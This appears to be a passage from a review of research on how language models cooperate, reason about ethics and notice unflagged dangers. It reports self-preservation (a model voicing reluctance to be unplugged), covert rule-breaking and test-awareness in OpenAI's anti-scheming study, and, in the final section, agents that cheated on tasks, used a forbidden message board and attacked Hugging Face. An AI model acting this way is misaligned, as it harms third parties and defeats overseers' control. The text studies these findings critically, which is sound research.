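Selfish choices also lowered group earnings. Over ten rounds, a group of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for a group of four o1 players. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding, and GPT-4o cooperated less as the rounds went on.

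These models are all old now, and newer ones don't follow the pattern. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation was more closely associated with a model's developer than with its size, generation or reasoning ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its "Thinking" version 26.5%, a gap of two points, compared with the gap of more than 90 points that Li and Shirado found in the previous generation.

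A low rate of cooperation doesn't always mean selfishness, because it depends on how the other player behaves. *SODE* (2026) compared play against generous and exploitative opponents and reports that reasoning models adjusted to the opponent more than ordinary models did. They mostly settled into mutual cooperation with generous opponents and mutual defection with exploitative ones. The adjustment ranged from 0.53 on the paper's scale for Qwen3-8B to 0.02 for Olmo. Refusing to be exploited is hardly a moral failing, and a model that always cooperates may be ignoring what the other player does.

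De Melo and colleagues checked for this kind of inattention with a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the other does, so nobody has a reason to defect. Newer reasoning models almost always cooperated, but older non-reasoning models did so less reliably, so they may not have fully understood the payoffs of either game. The older models' cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore weak evidence of anything like generosity, as is cooperation in the public goods game by people who misunderstand it.

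Removing reasoning can also make a model's behaviour vary widely between runs. In a prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B played without explicit reasoning after seeing 40 rounds of history. It cooperated 30.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 27.6 percentage points between runs. Gemma 3 12B and two Llama models cooperated in almost every round under the same conditions.

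A model's written reasoning can also include selfish arguments when selfishness gains it nothing. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studies tasks in which models lost nothing by helping another agent. OpenAI's o3 still often withheld help, and its reasoning contained 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position", although the tasks involved no market. The paper treats this as evidence of deliberate strategy but acknowledges that such text may rationalise a choice rather than determine it. The paper doesn't show whether o3 would have helped more if it had reasoned less.

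### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

The studies of cooperation mostly compare some reasoning with none. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of reasoning and looked for tasks on which models do worse with more of it. In the simplest task, a model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, along with an irrelevant riddle about a 61% probability, and must say how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% because it kept trying to use the riddle.

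In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits, and hours of study were the best predictor. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but had little connection with the grades. Giving it a few worked examples largely corrected this. The manager with the faulty heaters could make the same mistake by giving each new consideration too much weight, though nobody has shown that models do this in ethical choices.

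Gema and colleagues also tested models on safety questions. In one, the model is told that its developers have built a better assistant and will unplug it, and is asked whether it is okay with that. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off in 60% of its answers to such questions when it reasoned little, and in 47% when it reasoned most. It tended to deny having any preference in its short answers, but in longer ones it described a reluctance to stop helping people and often questioned whether that reluctance was real.

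OpenAI's o3 moved slightly the other way, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 71–72%. On most of the other safety questions, longer reasoning made no clear difference. The researchers chose to examine the unplugging questions because those had the clearest trend. With 15 sets of questions and several models, chance alone could produce a few trends, so the Claude result needs a new test before anyone relies heavily on it.

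It is also unclear whether the longer answers were worse. Stating a preference not to be switched off is different from resisting shutdown, and a flat denial of any preference may be no more accurate than a hesitant admission of one. The result still gives developers a reason to test models at every reasoning length they will offer, since a model can pass a safety test at one length and fail it at another.

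Kraishan tested whether longer reasoning protects models from ordinary errors of judgment. He gave seven models 30 management decisions, each in two versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as a number that might pull an estimate towards it. An irrelevant number or a change of wording can also distort an ethical decision, though these tests did not measure ethics.

Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning. Their average bias score was 0.03 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.07. Bias also did not reliably fall when the same model used more tokens. Because most of the models did not follow the requested token budgets, the experiment covers only a limited range, up to about 3,400 tokens per answer.

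A one-line instruction to restate every number in the question reduced the effect of irrelevant numbers on answers to all five questions that tested for it. The reduction was small and not quite statistically significant (p = .057), but it is consistent with the human experiments in which writing a reason changed what people did and waiting alone did not.

### Training models to reason about rules

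If the content of reasoning matters more than its length, developers could train models to think about the right things. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried this in *Deliberative Alignment*. In the first stage, they show a model a request together with the relevant safety rules and have it write reasoning that applies those rules. They keep the best examples, delete the rules from the request, and train the model on what remains so it learns to recall the rules unaided. In the second stage, they give it more requests, and a second model that can see the rules scores its answers. The second model doesn't see the reasoning, because rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach a model to hide what drives its answers.

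OpenAI's o1 models, which received this training, were better than GPT-4o at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers, and they refused fewer harmless requests. Their reasoning resembles the normative deliberation that Arkan Tunç and colleagues studied in people.

More reasoning may help such a model even after training. Gema and colleagues cite Zaremba et al. (2025), who found that models were harder to manipulate when given more room to reason, although they sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops. A trick request often hides a forbidden question inside a permitted one, and a model is more likely to notice this if it works through the request first.

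In a 2025 study with Apollo Research, OpenAI applied the method to covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from a user. The researchers trained two models to reason about principles of openness, then tested them in situations meant to elicit covert actions. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. These tests come closer to measuring conduct than the dilemmas in *Think Before You Lie* do, because the models had to act and not just give advice.

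The trained models' reasoning also included more remarks that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that such remarks made covert behaviour less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore be due to the models' awareness that they might be in a test.

Neither study isolates the effect of reasoning, because the training also changes the model. A model that has practised applying a rule thousands of times may also follow it when answering immediately. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing models with and without the training, each answering both immediately and after reasoning. If the trained model behaves just as well when it answers immediately, the deliberation took place mostly during training, as it did for the nurse who no longer has to think before she recognises a false chart.

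## Whether AI models notice ethical stakes they were not asked about

In the experiments on longer reasoning, researchers told the models what was at stake, but an AI assistant in an office usually isn't told. Someone asks it to total a column of invoices or tidy up a patient's chart, and any wrongdoing is in the material without being pointed out. To notice it, the model needs moral recognition, which papers on AI often call "moral sensitivity".

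### What a prepared dilemma gives away

Few tests measure whether a model notices ethical stakes without being prompted. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the vast majority used prepared scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how writers make the moral stakes of a short story obvious. They keep only the details whose moral importance is clear, choose loaded words such as "steal" or "lie", leave out anything striking but irrelevant, and end with a question that forces a choice. Readers also assume that a short story mentions only what matters.

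In a typical test, the model might read that a nurse sees a colleague invent blood pressure readings, then decide whether she should report him or protect their friendship. The scenario already states the wrongdoing, so the model doesn't have to recognise it. In a harder version, the model would summarise a page of ward notes about meals, visitors and medication. The notes would show that the colleague entered six readings in two minutes while the ward's only cuff was away for repair. The model would have to work out for itself that the readings could not be real.

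### Moral features among irrelevant details

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments with six language models and members of the public. Each model or person advised a character in a story. The models and people listed up to five features the character should consider, weighted them, gave reasons, recommended an action and identified what other information would help. Nearly 600 other people in each experiment then compared the answers in pairs.

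The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published research. For the second, the researchers wrote 12 new scenarios in plainer language and added irrelevant details. In one, Ethan visits a home on behalf of a cat rescue. The children are thin, their clothes are threadbare and boxes cover the floors. A train passes and dogs bark. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and describes what he saw to his boss, who tells him not to tell anyone else. The story does not mention that the children may be neglected.

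The researchers scored each model relative to the human answers. A score of 0.33, for example, means that assessors would prefer the model's answer about 58% of the time, because 1/(1 + exp(−0.33)) is about 0.58. The table shows the scores for identifying moral features converted to percentages in this way.

| Model | Preferred to the human answer, published scenarios | Preferred to the human answer, new scenarios |
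|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |

No model did significantly worse than people on the published scenarios, but three did on the new ones. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighting the features in the new scenarios. No model was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, so the models' weakness seems to be picking out what matters. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

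However, Kilov and colleagues compared the best human answer to each scenario with each model's first answer, which favours the humans in both experiments. The new scenarios also differed from the published ones in several ways, so the models may have done worse because of the irrelevant details, the plainer language, or the absence of these stories from their training data.

Even the new scenarios did not test whether a model notices an ethical issue unprompted, because the models were told to expect questions about the moral aspects of the story. The models were therefore more like the viewers who were watching for a theft than those who were counting white shirts. Newer versions had also replaced all six models by the time Kilov and colleagues published the paper in the IASEAI conference proceedings in July 2026.

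### Adding noise to the same case

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, later introduced MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short cases, in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They asked eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list all the morally relevant features of each case. To see how noise affected the answers, they repeated the question after adding irrelevant details, an unrelated chat history, or a short story with a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant tone.

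A computer program converted each listed feature into a vector, a string of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers compared these vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For each feature in one list, they found the closest match in the other and averaged the similarity scores. Lists for the clean and noisy versions of a case had an average similarity between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. Lists for unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69.

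The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the researchers conclude that it left the features' moral content largely intact. To check the method, they also tested a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. Its similarity scores fell to about the level for unrelated cases under several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect a serious failure.

The average similarity score could still miss a small loss. Suppose a model lists five features of a clean case, repeats four of them exactly in the noisy version and drops the fifth, whose closest match scores 0.61. The average is 0.92, higher than any of the eight models achieved, although the missing feature may be the one that matters most. The researchers also combined three answers to each version before comparing them, so a feature that a model mentions only one time in three would count as found, but a user who asks once would probably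 not see it.

The cases were also easier to recognise as moral than ordinary office documents would be. The researchers chose them partly by their scores on a dictionary of words associated with morality, so the cases contain some of the loaded language that the laboratory's earlier paper criticised. The results are encouraging, but they don't show that models have overcome the weakness in the earlier experiment, because both the models and the method changed.

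Irrelevant material may also affect what a model chooses without changing which features it lists. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short texts and 30 images with no bearing on the moral questions that followed. A text might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They placed these before scenarios from three existing tests, including 687 clear-cut choices such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run.

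The researchers measured what share of the two actions' combined probability went to the one that follows a moral rule. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, unpleasant texts lowered this share by more than 30 percentage points on average in the clear-cut cases. But pleasant and neutral texts lowered it too, so much of the drop came from adding any text. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered the share by at most a little over 10 points in any model. Images had much weaker effects.

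GPT-4.1 was the only large model in the study, and the texts did not significantly change its judgments of other people's behaviour. The other three had 3 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the most striking results may be weak evidence about current leading models. MORPH-1K tested larger and newer models with the same 30 texts, but it measured lists of features rather than choices, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

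### Dangers outside the task

Researchers have to give a model another task to test whether it mentions something important that nobody asked about. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans. Each included a nodule (a small growth in the lung) and an unrelated danger, such as a collapsed lung that could quickly kill the patient. Shin sometimes asked the model for all clinically significant findings and sometimes for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

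The inattentional gap is the rate at which a model reports the danger under the open instruction minus the rate under the narrow task. It covers only cases in which the model reported the danger when asked openly, which excludes dangers the model could not identify. GPT-4o reported practically every danger under the open instruction but 8% (about 5 out of 64) during the nodule work-up, a gap of 1.00 − 0.08 = 0.92.

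Shin tested four models on all 64 descriptions and three flagship models on 24 of them. Under the open instruction, all the models always or almost always reported the danger.

| Model | Descriptions | Reported the danger during a narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 0–9% |
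| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 83–96% |

The range for a flagship model covers results from both the nodule work-up and a stricter instruction to report only the nodule. None of the four models in the larger test reported any of the dangers under the stricter instruction. The gap seems to depend more on a model's developer than on its size, though seven models from three companies are too few to establish this.

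The exact figures are uncertain. Shin built the 64 descriptions by combining eight nodules with eight dangers, so they are not 64 independent cases. Allowing for this, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's 8% runs from 0 to 23%. Shin also used two other language models to classify whether each answer mentioned the danger, but gave them only its first 1,500 characters. When Shin repeated the nodule task three weeks later and gave the classifying models whole answers, the two GPT-4o models' answers mentioned the danger 19–20% of the time. That would reduce the gap from about 0.92 to about 0.80, which is still large.

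GPT-5's rate of zero is uncertain. Many of its answers were empty because it used up its reasoning allowance, which left only nine usable pairs of answers for the nodule work-up and 21 for the stricter instruction. With no reports in nine cases, the true rate could still be as high as 34%. Shin left out the empty answers, much as some researchers left out late answers in the cooperation experiments. If GPT-5 reasoned longest when it had noticed the danger and was deciding whether to mention it, leaving out the empty answers would have removed the cases in which it noticed.

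Shin also varied how many questions about the nodule the model had to answer. One question was enough to make the models omit nearly all the dangers. Claude Haiku reported none of them with one question but 88% with three, while the OpenAI models still reported none. If mental load were the cause, as it seems to be in people who keep two counts instead of one, more questions should have led to more omissions. Shin suggests that a narrow question limits what a model includes in its answer, and that longer answers leave more room for other findings.

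### Overlooking a danger or obeying an instruction

A model that mentions only the nodule may just be doing what the user asked. Shin replies that inattentional blindness arises the same way in people, who miss the gorilla because they were told to count passes. On this view, the instruction creates an attentional set in both cases. Shin cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether a patient had melanoma.

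The reply explains why an instruction can cause an omission, but it does not show whether the model recognised the danger. Researchers asked the people who counted passes whether they had noticed anything unusual, whereas Shin's main measure was whether the model mentioned the information without being asked. A model told to mention nothing else could recognise the danger and still leave it out, so the omission is not evidence that it failed to notice. The ordinary request for a nodule work-up is a fairer test because it does not forbid other findings.

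Asking a model afterwards can't establish whether it noticed the danger at first, because it can reread the scan description when it receives the new question, whereas the runners in the staged fight experiment could not look again. The model's written reasoning might show whether it considered the danger, although this reasoning is an imperfect record.

Claude Opus 4.8 plainly recognised at least some of the dangers. In one answer, it mentioned "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore", although it was asked to discuss only the nodule. It still reported 96% of the dangers when it was told not to mention any other finding or safety warning and that doing so would count as failure.

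Shin argues that omitting a collapsed lung from a report is no safer when the model is following instructions, since the patient's condition goes unreported either way. That is true for the patient, but the remedy depends on the cause. A model that recognises the danger and leaves it out needs permission or training to report it, while one that fails to recognise it needs to examine the scan more broadly.

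The experiment is also only indirect evidence about ethics. A collapsed lung is a danger, not a wrong someone has committed, and medical texts often label such findings as urgent. So a model that reports every collapsed lung might still overlook a forged signature on the consent form.

### Asking for a check

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had nine models perform nine ordinary tasks, such as translation and summarising, on 1,357 harmful texts that broke OpenAI's usage rules. On average, the models produced harmful output for 51% of the texts they had to translate. For each text, Qwen3 produced harmful output in about four of the nine tasks on average, compared with only 0.2 for Llama 3.

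An explicit instruction to perform a safety check greatly reduced harmful output. The models could therefore often identify the problem, but did not act on it when the user asked only for a translation. The study measures whether models stop rather than whether they notice the problem. Stopping is not always right, since a police officer may have a good reason to want a threatening letter translated.

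Another option is to have a second model look for what the first left out. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original scan descriptions and 24 nodule reports by GPT-4o mini, none of which mentioned the danger. Shin instructed Claude to flag any critical finding that a report had omitted, and it restored the missing finding in all 24.

Shin also tested Claude on 24 matching descriptions with no danger besides the nodule, because a reviewer that raised an alarm every time would also have caught every danger. Claude raised three false alerts (12%). In one, it disputed how the report had classified the nodule, and in the other two, it objected that the report didn't state that something was normal or stable. It did not invent an urgent finding in any of them.

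With so few cases, the true false-alert rate could be between about 3% and 32%. Even at 12%, most alerts may be false if dangers are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports omit a danger. A reviewer that catches all 50 would also flag about 119 of the other 950 reports, so only about 30% of its alerts would be real, and doctors might start to ignore them.

The reviewer was also told specifically to flag critical medical findings, which would not necessarily lead it to notice a forged signature. Shin did not test a more general instruction to flag anything unethical, which might catch more wrongs but also raise more false alerts.

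### Whether longer reasoning helps a model notice

No published experiment appears to have varied a model's reasoning budget while leaving the ethical stakes unmentioned. Shaw and colleagues found that turning reasoning on reduced the effect of irrelevant texts without removing it, but their scenarios stated the moral choice explicitly. In one case, Qwen3-4B's reasoning linked the irrelevant text to the decision by suggesting that an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood. MORPH-1K ran every model at high reasoning effort, so it has no comparison with shorter reasoning.

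Shin tested a reasoning model, GPT-5, on dangers it had not been asked to look for. The results suggest that being able to reason does not guarantee that a model will report such dangers, but Shin did not vary how much GPT-5 reasoned. Longer reasoning could give a model more chances to notice that something is wrong, but it could also keep the model working on the details of its assigned task.

A better experiment would ask a model to total a set of invoices, some from a supplier whose address is the manager's home. Researchers would vary the reasoning budget, check how much reasoning the model actually used, and include innocent sets of invoices to measure false alarms. They would record separately whether the reasoning mentioned the address and whether the answer did.

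Suppose a model with a small reasoning budget noticed the address in 20 out of 100 sets and reported it in 15. With a large budget, it might notice the address in 60 but still report it in only 15, because it concluded that the user wanted only a total. Researchers who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that longer reasoning had not improved recognition.

### Agents that noticed and went ahead

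The difference between noticing an ethical problem and acting on it matters more when models work as agents, carrying out tasks on computers, than when they only answer questions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models with high scores on tests of moral judgment can still act destructively as agents when they face conflicting goals or social pressure.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 exchanged messages on a board they were not supposed to have, and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

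One investigation found that the agents realised the attack on Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought the cheating research would be useful and were inclined to help the other agents. This looks like a failure to act on what they had recognised rather than a failure of recognition. However, an agent can call an attack unethical without considering who it might harm, such as the people whose private data Hugging Face stores.

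The finding also depends heavily on AI analysis. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the work. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. If the finding is still correct, a reviewer that only pointed out that the attack was wrong would have told these agents nothing new. To stop them, someone would have had to give them a stronger reason or block their access.
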